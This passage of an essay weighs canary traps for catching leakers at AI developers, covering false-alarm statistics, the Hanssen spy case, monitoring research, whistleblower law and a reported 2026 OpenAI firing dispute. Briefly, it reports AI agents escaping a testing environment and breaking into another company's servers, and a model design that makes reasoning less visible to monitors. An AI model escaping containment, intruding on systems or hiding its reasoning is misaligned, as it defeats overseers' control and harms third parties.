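Canaries still have an advantage over the systems Axelsson considered, which inspected all activity on a network. In Axelsson's example, a small office generated a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 records. Only contact with a canary triggers an alert, so far fewer events can cause a false alarm. The developer in the first row of the table would have about 32 alerts a year, or one every 11 or 12 days, and could investigate them all.

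After repeated false alarms, people stop looking. A security officer who has just cleared 19 researchers who triggered a canary out of curiosity may not examine the twentieth closely. Axelsson cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

An alert that is right 5 per cent of the time is still useful, since an employee who triggers one is about 50 times as likely to be a leaker as a colleague picked at random. That justifies spending an hour checking the access logs, but not making an accusation. The absence of an alert only lowers the chance that an employee is leaking from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000, so a developer shouldn't treat people who have never triggered an alert as cleared.

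### What a second signal adds

Suppose the developer also has software that notices unusual uploads to personal accounts, and that it too flags half of leakers and 1 per cent of honest staff in a year. Suppose also that the two signals are independent, meaning that an honest employee who sets off one is no more likely than other honest employees to set off the other, and likewise for leakers. Both signals would then flag about 0.3 honest employees a year (2,997 × 0.01 × 0.01) and 0.75 leakers (3 × 0.5 × 0.5). About 71 per cent of the people flagged by both would be leakers, compared with 5 per cent if the developer used only one signal.

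A rule that required both the canary alert and the uploads would miss three-quarters of leakers. A developer could instead use the alert to decide whom to check and the uploads to decide whom to question.

A second alert from another decoy adds much less. Most of the 30 honest employees flagged in the first year would be people who like to explore folders, and they would probably open other decoys too. If half of them opened a second decoy, and half of the detected leakers did too, the suspects would include 15 honest employees and an average of 0.75 leakers. Leakers would still make up 5 per cent of the suspects, although two alerts would make each suspect look twice as guilty.

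An AI agent might open 20 decoys in a minute while carrying out a single request, so investigators should count those alerts as one event. They should also be wary of treating a large download by the same agent as separate evidence, because the same request may have caused both. A useful second signal has different innocent explanations from the first. Payments from a competitor would be such a signal, since neither curiosity nor a badly worded request to an agent would produce them.

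### The wrong suspect in the Hanssen case

Investigators who treat a plausible suspect as a proven one can pursue the wrong person. In the 1990s, the FBI was looking for a Russian spy in US intelligence, and for years it believed the spy was Brian Kelley, an undercover CIA officer. The real spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent.

The FBI came to suspect Kelley without a canary, partly because someone had warned the Russians about an investigation he had started into Felix Bloch, a State Department official. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the investigation and that the investigators "eliminated everybody but me". But the leaker was Hanssen, who was not a CIA officer and so could not have been on a list of them. A marked copy can mislead investigators in the same way if the list of recipients leaves out people who saw the document.

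The initial mistake was understandable. According to FBI Studies (2023), a Russian source had wrongly reported that the spy was in the CIA. What happened next is harder to excuse. The FBI secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and followed him around the clock. It also set two traps:

1. Investigators invented a case about a defector and told Kelley that he had to take a lie-detector test to join it. He passed.
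2. An FBI agent posing as a Russian intelligence officer came to his door and offered to help him leave the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning.

Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, told CBS News that investigators took both results as signs of an exceptionally skilled spy. If so, their reasoning was wrong, because passing a test must make guilt less likely if failing it would make guilt more likely. Suppose the investigators had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Kelley was a spy. Suppose also that an innocent officer would report the visitor 90 per cent of the time and a spy, suspecting a trap, 30 per cent. Once Kelley reported the visit, the chance should have fallen to 25 per cent (0.15/(0.15 + 0.45)).

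Investigators also found a hand-drawn map of a park where the FBI had seen Russian agents. They thought it showed places where Kelley left documents, but he said it was his jogging map. Innocent people can look suspicious by chance. If investigators check 20 unrelated things about an innocent person, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same would apply to an innocent employee whom a canary had singled out.

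In August 1999, investigators confronted Kelley and, according to Moustakas, threatened to charge him with capital crimes. They told his sisters, his daughters and his colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half. The FBI bought a Russian intelligence file that contained a recording of the spy's voice, and someone at the bureau recognised it as Hanssen's. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the FBI apologised to Kelley five months later, under pressure from Congress. He returned to the CIA and worked there until 2006.

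Another CIA officer wrote on ClearanceJobs that several officers had lost their posts in the same search and that investigators eventually cleared them all.

### How the mistake lasted

The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) accepts that Kelley, whom it calls only "the CIA suspect", was a reasonable initial suspect. But because the investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had picked him out, they were slow to reconsider when they found no conclusive evidence. About a third of the team believed him, according to CBS News.

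Senior managers also had doubts, but often deferred to the people working on the case. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley's guilt as certain and left out weaknesses in the evidence, so the lawyers who might have challenged the case couldn't judge it properly. Throughout the search, until late 2000, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

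David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the information had pointed to the CIA and that he wouldn't do anything differently. He said that Kelley "may have been wronged", but that the FBI caught the spy in the end. The FBI identified Hanssen from the recording, not through its years of pursuing Kelley.

An AI developer could avoid some of this by writing down, before it sets a trap, which result would count in the suspect's favour. It could also give a lawyer outside the investigation all the evidence, including results that don't fit the case against the suspect. The inspector general similarly recommended that Justice Department lawyers take full part once suspicion had settled on one person. A developer also needs to keep considering other suspects, including the security staff who run the canaries.

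Too much fear of false alarms also does harm. In 1994, after the arrest of another spy, FBI managers proposed random lie-detector tests for staff. Their superiors refused, largely because they worried about false positives. That worry was legitimate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that such screening may force an organisation to either sacrifice many loyal employees' careers or spend heavily on investigating them all. But Hanssen later said he would never have become a spy if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

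The FBI could have run a more precise test by checking the searches made in its case-management system, which could record them, but it rarely did. Hanssen searched the system for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The inspector general thought he would have struggled to explain these searches. Hanssen also looked through secret espionage cases unrelated to his job, so a decoy case file might well have attracted him. Other agents might have opened it out of curiosity, but hardly any of them would also have searched for his exchange sites.

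### When honest colleagues believe the canary

False content can do harm even if the company handles every alert perfectly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't discuss this harm in their entry on canary traps.

Suppose 40 researchers each receive a slightly different training recipe and one of them is a leaker. The other 39 have a document that may contain a wrong number. If that number is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, an experiment that uses it may fail. A week-long experiment on 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each would cost $336,000. The larger loss might come from the team abandoning a good method because it thinks the method failed.

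Small changes can also mislead researchers. If the security team gives two researchers different settings for the same experiment and their results differ, the researchers may spend weeks looking for the cause.

False information in a safety document could harm people outside the company. Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model that gives dangerous instructions in more than 5 per cent of tests. The true figure is 5.1 per cent, but one executive's copy shows 4.9. That executive may vote to release a model that the rule forbids. An outside evaluator or regulator who received an altered copy would also be working from false information, and would find it hard to trust the developer's documents again.

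Internal AI agents can spread the error further. An agent that reads a whole repository may include a false setting in a summary for someone who never saw the original. This also weakens the canary, because if the agent repeats one researcher's version to a colleague who then leaks it, the altered number will point to the wrong person.

### Remedies and what they give away

The simplest remedy is to make only harmless changes. A recipe could tell one reader to save the model every 500 steps and another every 510, with no effect on the training. Three such settings with ten values each would allow 1,000 versions. But a leaker can leave out details that don't matter, whereas anyone who wants to use the recipe needs the learning rate. Still, I think harmless changes are the only kind a developer should allow in a safety document that people will use to make a decision. Even then, it should not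 change test results that are close to a limit.

A developer that plants false information needs a register of where each false item is, what is false about it and who received it. Someone can then check documents against the register before a major experiment or a release decision. But a thief who reads the register can avoid every canary in it, or frame a colleague by leaking that colleague's version.

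Hanssen's case shows how easily such a list could leak. The FBI had meant to keep documents about its search for the spy off its case-management system, because many people distrusted the system's security, but staff uploaded many of them through mistakes and poor training. Hanssen found them in the spring of 1999 and learned Kelley's name within a day. He then decided to warn the Russians about the investigation.

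Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend codenames for sets of secrets and say that the list linking each codename to its contents is itself sensitive. A register of canaries needs at least as much protection. If any employee can ask whether a document is genuine, a thief can too. It would be safer for one or two custodians to check every important decision document routinely, so that nobody has to ask. However, those custodians could defeat the whole system, and a canary would be unlikely to catch them.

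Software could do some of the checking without a central list if it recognised decoys by a hidden code computed with a secret key, as in a system that Homoliak and colleagues describe. A developer could then stop its own AI agents from using decoys as sources, but a thief who obtained the key could also recognise the decoys. If an agent openly refused to use a file, its user would learn that the file was false.

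Expiry dates limit how long a false document can mislead people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that working copies of sensitive data become inaccessible after a set time or at the end of a project. A developer could remove its decoys on the same schedule. It would need to replace them to keep catching people who search, and the NCSC found in its trials that keeping deception up to date takes continuing effort.

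Expiry doesn't remove a false number that somebody has already copied into a notebook or a program. To fix those copies, the developer has to issue a correction, which shows every reader, including the leaker, which detail was false. The developer could hide the canary among genuine corrections by updating several settings at once, but a leaker who kept the old version could still compare the two.

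## How monitoring and traps affect employees

No published study appears to have measured whether canaries make employees trust their employer less. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokns* came closest, but it measured whether people misused data after a warning, not how they felt about whoever set the trap.

The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from research on electronic monitoring at work and on simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Monitoring can make employees feel watched, and simulated phishing deceives them. A canary programme may do both, though most employees will never knowingly encounter a canary.

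### Electronic monitoring

Two meta-analyses combine the results of monitoring studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) uses 70 samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) uses 73 samples with 17,512 people, but it is a draft, and the version published in 2022 drew on more data. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1.

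| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (6,304 people) | −0.01 (9,497 people) |
| Stress | 0.19 (3,467 people) | 0.11 (8,194 people) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (3,044 people) | −0.10 (3,258 people) |
| Rule-breaking | Not reported | 0.09 (2,815 people) |

Both teams linked monitoring to more stress, and neither found a clear effect on overall performance. Only Siegel and colleagues found a reliable fall in satisfaction, and it was small. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that about 46 per cent of the monitored half were more satisfied than the typical employee, compared with 54 per cent of the unmonitored half.

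The link between monitoring and stress appeared in field studies (0.16) but not in laboratory ones (0.00). An hour in a laboratory may be too short for monitoring to wear people down. But most of the field studies compared workplaces that already differed, and those that monitor people may be stressful for other reasons.

These averages probably overstate the effect of canaries in one respect. Much of the fieldwork took place in call centres, where software measures people all day. When the monitoring system gave people feedback on their work, the correlation was −0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. A canary doesn't score anyone's work, and it records nothing until somebody opens or uses it.

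Canaries depend on secrecy, but Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose was associated with worse attitudes (−0.27), although that figure comes from only three studies and could be due to chance.

### Whether monitored people break more rules

A developer would have a bigger problem if its precautions made people more willing to steal. The correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and rule-breaking doesn't establish that monitoring has this effect. It comes from 11 samples, mostly from field studies, and a company may have introduced monitoring because its staff were already breaking rules. "Rule-breaking" also included browsing the web at work, which is much less serious than selling a training recipe.

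Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, describe a survey with the same weakness. They asked more than 100 US employees about their behaviour at work. The monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment.

Their second study was an experiment, so it gives stronger evidence about cause. They gave 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, which Thiel and colleagues think explains the cheating. Treating participants respectfully and paying them the promised reward reduced the effect.

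Thiel and colleagues' result may not hold for serious theft, because cheating on a researcher's task carries little risk, while an engineer who steals model weights could go to prison. They note that monitoring has deterred theft by restaurant workers, whose employers watch for one specific act and punish it. A canary is closer to that monitoring than to software that takes a screenshot every ten minutes.

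*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, measured theft by participants. About 10 per cent stole, and monitoring made no difference. But it made people less punctual, which the researchers interpreted as retaliation for being distrusted. This suggests that distrust may harm an employer in ways it isn't monitoring.

Resentment would matter more for some insiders than for others. How the company has treated its employees might influence an engineer deciding what to copy before leaving for a competitor, or someone thinking of calling a journalist. Good treatment won't make a spy who joined on a foreign state's orders more loyal.

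### Giving people reasons to be loyal

Some employees hold back from cheating because they feel they owe their employer something. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the economist James Rebitzer and his colleagues argue that this goodwill restrains employees when nobody is watching, and that strict monitoring may erode it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division make a similar argument about insiders, recommending that organisations combine monitoring with what they call positive incentives, such as engaging work, good relations between colleagues, and support from the organisation when an employee has a problem. They conducted a small survey of members of an information-sharing group for insider-threat specialists. Respondents whose organisations appeared more supportive tended to report less misbehaviour by insiders.

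The survey was exploratory and can't show that support prevented incidents. A company with few incidents may find it easier to be generous to its staff. The respondents also worked on insider threats, so they may not know how supported other employees feel, and they could count only the misbehaviour they had discovered. Still, unlike a decoy, fair treatment has benefits even if it never stops a theft.

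### Employers who send fake phishing emails

Simulated phishing is probably the most common way employers deceive their staff. A fake email might tell employees to renew their access badges. Anyone who clicks the link, or in some tests enters a password, usually sees a page that reveals the test and offers advice.

Large trials suggest that phishing training does little good. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated campaigns over eight months, involving more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Training reduced the average failure rate by just 2 per cent compared with a control group that saw only an error page after clicking, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an earlier 15-month trial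 with more than 14,000 employees, which found that training could make people more likely to fall for later emails.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports somewhat better results among 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, who each received three fake emails over six weeks. Of the 127 people in the control group who entered their details at least once, ten did so all three times, compared with one of the 151 who saw a training page and two of the 136 who saw only a warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The warning worked about as well as the training page, so the benefit probably came from the reminder.

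*Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) reports that employees clicked less often as a long series of tests went on. But without a control group, such a fall may only mean that the later emails were less convincing. In Ho and colleagues' trial, 1 or 2 per cent of recipients clicked on dull emails, while about 30 per cent clicked on the most tempting ones.

More than 56 per cent of the healthcare employees clicked on at least one fake link during the study, so a decoy as tempting as a good phishing email could catch a large share of an honest workforce. These findings don't show that canaries fail, since canaries are meant to detect leakers, not to teach employees.

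### Stress, resentment and owning up

Many employees seem to tolerate simulated phishing. In *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues studied an unannounced campaign at a manufacturer with more than 16,000 employees. They surveyed 408 people who had just clicked on a fake email or reported one. Those who had clicked rated their stress at 5.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.4 for those who had reported one.

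The clickers gave an ordinary working day almost the same score, 5.5, so that gap may not be harm caused by the test. The reporters gave an ordinary day 4.8, so some of the difference may be their relief or pride at having spotted the fake. The clickers did say they felt slightly more stressed than before.

About 84 per cent of the people who gave usable written answers called the campaign effective. Two mentioned mistrust, and one wrote of feeling "worthless within the company". Only 5.4 per cent of those who had clicked or reported took part in the survey, and the angriest employees may have chosen not to. Lain and colleagues also found mostly favourable views in Switzerland, but their 25 respondents were volunteers at a company that had run such tests for years.

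Critics think the damage to trust is serious. *Still treating users as the enemy* (2021), a post by Steven Murdoch and Angela Sasse on the blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that people who feel tricked by their company will want to hit back, and won't make an effort on security when nobody is watching. Melanie Volkamer, a security researcher, told IT Pro that employees may conclude "maybe they also try to trick me in other situations" (*How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff*).

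Sasse also worked on the study of the manufacturer, where most participants approved. The two positions are compatible if employees' reactions depend on what the employer does. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how Tribune Publishing caused public outrage by sending staff a phishing test that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000, after years of layoffs and pay cuts. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a decoy file about redundancies or executive pay. Many honest employees would open it and have good reason to be angry when they learned it was a decoy.

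A canary programme also needs honest employees to admit it when they trigger a canary. If a researcher who opens a strange file tells the security team at once, investigators may settle the alert in minutes. Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial is mildly encouraging, because employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout, but reporting a stranger's email is easier than reporting one's own mistake. Schwab and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had interacted with a simulated phishing email felt ashamed and did nothing. They also cite other researchers' concern that punishment discourages reporting.

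Rewards may not make employees report more. A Swiss company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but they reported no more than the others did.

### The argument over intrusiveness

For employees, the best argument for canaries is that the alternatives can be worse. Software that reads everyone's messages collects private information about every employee every day, while a false credential collects information only about people who use it. Ravid and colleagues classify monitoring of personal thoughts and feelings, including the content of personal email, as the most invasive kind.

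Honest employees may seldom set off a canary. If canaries flag 1 per cent of honest staff a year, an honest employee who stays for five years has about a 5 per cent chance of setting one off (1 − 0.99⁵). At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 0.5 per cent.

The argument that canaries protect employees' privacy works only if the company gives up some other monitoring in exchange. But a developer needs access logs to investigate an alert, and RAND's researchers recommend canary traps alongside surveillance of the staff who handle critical secrets. If the company already reads an employee's messages, adding decoys gives that employee no more privacy.

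Opponents object that planting canaries treats all employees as suspects and deceives them. A lock on a server room also treats everyone as a possible thief, but it doesn't involve lying to them. The few employees who set off a canary will also tell colleagues. If a company of 3,000 questions 30 innocent employees a year, and each tells ten different colleagues, a tenth of the workforce will have heard about it within a year.

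Canaries might also make researchers share less. A researcher who knows that every copy of a report is marked may hesitate to forward hers to a colleague who needs it, because if he leaks it, the marks will point to her. She may let him request his own copy instead, or not mention the report at all. A researcher who has heard about decoys may also stop reading other teams' notes.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The harm would probably be small at a company that already compartmentalizes its secrets, since its researchers have few notes from other teams to read, but it could be large at one where researchers get many of their ideas by browsing one another's work.

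The effect on employees also depends on the kind of canary. A false key in a storage system deceives almost nobody except people who go looking for keys. Marked wording makes every reader a suspect but doesn't mislead them. A false training recipe would probably damage trust the most, because employees who had relied on it would discover that their employer planned the error.

Recruitment could also suffer. *Workplace Surveillance*, by Ethical Systems, cites a 2017 study in which people judged a company less ethical if it monitored its staff heavily, and the usual justifications did not change their judgment. AI developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers, who can easily go elsewhere.

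### Announced, secret or jointly overseen

Announcing canaries would mean telling staff that they exist, why they are used, and what happens after an alert, but not where they are. Research on monitoring mostly supports this. Besides Ravid and colleagues' finding on transparency, Thiel and colleagues mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 per cent. Canaries may still work after they are announced, since professional attackers who had heard that a network might contain deception still set off its decoys.

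There is some evidence against telling employees about canaries. Participants in an experiment by Thiel and colleagues cheated more because they had been told about the surveillance. A secret programme would avoid that effect for as long as it stayed secret.

A canary programme might not stay secret for long, because each employee interviewed after a false alarm learns about it. Simulated phishing offers some reassurance, since many companies don't announce their tests. Of the 179 people in Schwab and colleagues' study who had been through one, 64 per cent said they had received no warning. But employees normally find out about those tests within seconds and face nothing worse than a training page. An employee who learns that investigators spent a month checking her logs over a planted file will probably be more upset.

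Schwab and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the consequences matter more than the secrecy. In it, 793 people in the UK each read one version of a plan for a phishing test and rated it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable).

| Feature of the plan | Change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Employees consent in advance | +0.9 |
| The fake email promises more pay | −0.5 |
| Anyone who clicks has to do training | No clear change |
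| Anyone who clicks has to attend an interview | −1.6 |
| Anyone who clicks loses their job | −3.4 |

By these estimates, a test without consent or consequences would score about 6.5, while one with consent that got people fired would score only 4.0. The participants were judging an imaginary company, and real employees might react differently. They might also accept harsher consequences for opening a secret file than for clicking a link. Even so, the estimates suggest that announcing canaries matters less than not treating each alert as proof of guilt.

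In a jointly overseen programme, people outside the security team would help set the rules. A works council (an elected body that represents employees) could approve which kinds of canary the company may use, who sees the alerts and when investigators may question someone. It could also check whether the company kept to those rules. Members wouldn't need to know where any canary was, so the arrangement needn't help a thief on the council much.

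No study seems to have compared joint oversight with the alternatives. The manufacturer's works council approved Schöps and colleagues' research, but there is no evidence that employees accepted the phishing test for that reason. Thiel and colleagues recommend giving staff a say in when monitoring is appropriate. They also found that fair treatment reduced cheating, but the fair treatment they tested was politeness and keeping a promise to pay, which a security team can offer without a council.

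Joint oversight has one advantage that doesn't depend on those studies. Employees can't see how the security team uses its alerts, so they have to trust its promise not to use canaries to find out who complained to a regulator or raised a safety concern. They have better reason to trust that promise if a representative can inspect the records.

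## When the leaked material is a safety warning

A marked incident report can be traced to the employee who leaked it, whether they sold it to a rival or sent it to a regulator. A developer that puts canaries in safety documents may therefore identify someone whose disclosure the law protects.

A developer could learn a whistleblower's name without trying to. Suppose an engineer sends a regulator a report on a failed safety test, and the file contains a beacon. If the beacon works when an official opens the file, the developer learns that somebody has complained, and probably who, before the regulator contacts it. Marked wording takes longer to reveal the engineer, but the developer can recognize it if the regulator quotes the report in a letter to the developer.

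An alert does not make it more likely that the leaker is a spy. Suppose that among people who leak safety documents, those giving a warning outnumber spies by four to one. If marks identify both groups equally often, the odds that the leaker was giving a warning are still four to one after an alert. If marks identify 80 per cent of the people giving a warning but only 20 per cent of spies, because spies are more likely to remove them, the odds rise to 16 to one (4 × 0.8/0.2).

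An honest employee who finds a false incident report planted as a decoy may believe it and tell a regulator. The regulator would then investigate an incident that never happened, and the developer would have to explain why it had planted the report.

### Who the law protects

Three laws matter most for AI developers in the United States and Europe. They differ in whom they protect, what a person may disclose and who may receive it.

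| Law | Who | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Any individual, including a contractor | A trade secret, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Information they have reasonable cause to believe shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
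| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learned of a breach through work | Information they have reasonable grounds to believe shows a breach of the AI Act | The company's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity only from liability under trade-secret law. It doesn't stop an employer from dismissing them. Nor does it excuse unlawful access, so an employee who used a planted password to collect evidence could still be liable for doing so.

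SB 53 forbids retaliation for protected disclosures, as well as contracts and policies that prevent them. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who reports a smaller danger is protected only if the danger involves a breach of SB 53's other rules.

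An engineer without safety duties has to rely on an older section of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. It doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law. It also exempts employers who act against staff for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer might try to use that exemption.

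The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority and the authority took no appropriate action, usually within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, which an engineer employed in San Francisco may find hard to use.

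A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

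None of the three laws in force lists outside safety evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, and only the EU directive protects some disclosures to the press. An employee who shows an evaluator a worrying test result may be doing a public service, but their main legal protection is the company's permission.

### Whether a company may try to identify the reporter

Neither the Defend Trade Secrets Act nor SB 53 expressly forbids an employer from trying to identify an employee who reported it. But SB 53 requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. A developer that used the marks on a document submitted this way to identify the employee would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

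Identifying a reporter also creates a legal risk for the company. An employee who sues for retaliation normally has to show that the employer knew or believed they had made the report, and an alert with their name on it would help prove this. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

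The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a broader rule against "any action to impede" a person from communicating with its staff about securities violations, which could include lying to investors about safety. The rule has no explicit provision on identifying a person who made a report, but a company that tried to do so might well be accused of impeding future reports.

EU law is stricter. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, staff who handle a report may not reveal the reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it for an investigation or court case. They shouldn't give a security team a marked document from a reporting channel, because the mark could identify the reporter. The directive doesn't clearly ban a company from investigating a leak to the press that the directive doesn't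 protect.

In 2018, two British regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying unsuccessfully to identify a whistleblower. In 2016, he had asked the bank's security team to find the author of an anonymous letter about a senior colleague. The regulators relied on conduct rules for senior bankers, and no equivalent rules apply to AI executives.

### Limits on covert monitoring

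US employers can generally monitor their own computers and accounts, particularly if staff have agreed to it, so logging who opened a decoy is unlikely to be unlawful in itself. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer may not spy on that activity or give the impression that it is doing so. A developer would therefore take a serious risk if it planted a false document about redundancies to see who passed it to colleagues. The Act might not protect employees who raise concerns about the safety of the public rather than the staff.

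Personal phones are more sensitive than company systems. California generally bars employers from asking for access to employees' personal accounts and messages, except when an employer reasonably believes they are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A marked copy that pointed to an employee could help justify such a request, even if the employee had sent the document to a regulator.

EU data protection law applies to canaries because marks and access logs can identify a person. The company needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, and normally has to tell employees what data it collects and why. It can probably do this without revealing where the canaries are. Employees also have a right not to face a serious decision based solely on automated processing, so a person should examine the evidence before an alert leads to dismissal.

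Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show the limits on secret monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether he had been told in advance about the extent of the monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days on reasonable suspicion of serious theft. On this reasoning, a short trap used to investigate a specific suspicion would be easier to defend than permanent secret marking of everyone's documents.

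### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows that a leak inquiry can be hard to separate from safety work. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and that METR published a detailed report in late August.

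Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact during the investigation. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of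 passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found their chats with him had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used a canary. The published accounts describe phone checks and chats, not planted files, marked copies or OpenAI's ChatGPT-based search tool.

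OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI didn't disclose the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

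The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source for The Information and say the article undermined their own work on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models. Each also answers a more specific accusation or suspicion:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
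- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni said he had discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with people outside OpenAI, with the knowledge of his managers and the support of senior staff. He says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

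Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while doing honest safety work. OpenAI hasn't said which rules it thinks the three broke, so outsiders can't judge. OpenAI also had reason to worry about espionage. Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer a few weeks earlier, accused of bugging a meeting room used by executives.

Marked copies might have helped the three. If The Information had quoted a marked document from someone else's copy, OpenAI would have had good evidence that the three weren't the source. But marks could also have misled the company. If Balesni had shared a marked document with an outside researcher, believing he had permission, and the researcher had passed it on, the marks would have led back to Balesni.

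SB 53 might protect all three for raising concerns with their managers, since their jobs involved safety. It is unlikely to protect them for what they told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. If Korbak's conversations were part of his job, as he says, he was authorised to have them and didn't need whistleblower protection.

### The effect on colleagues, and what followed

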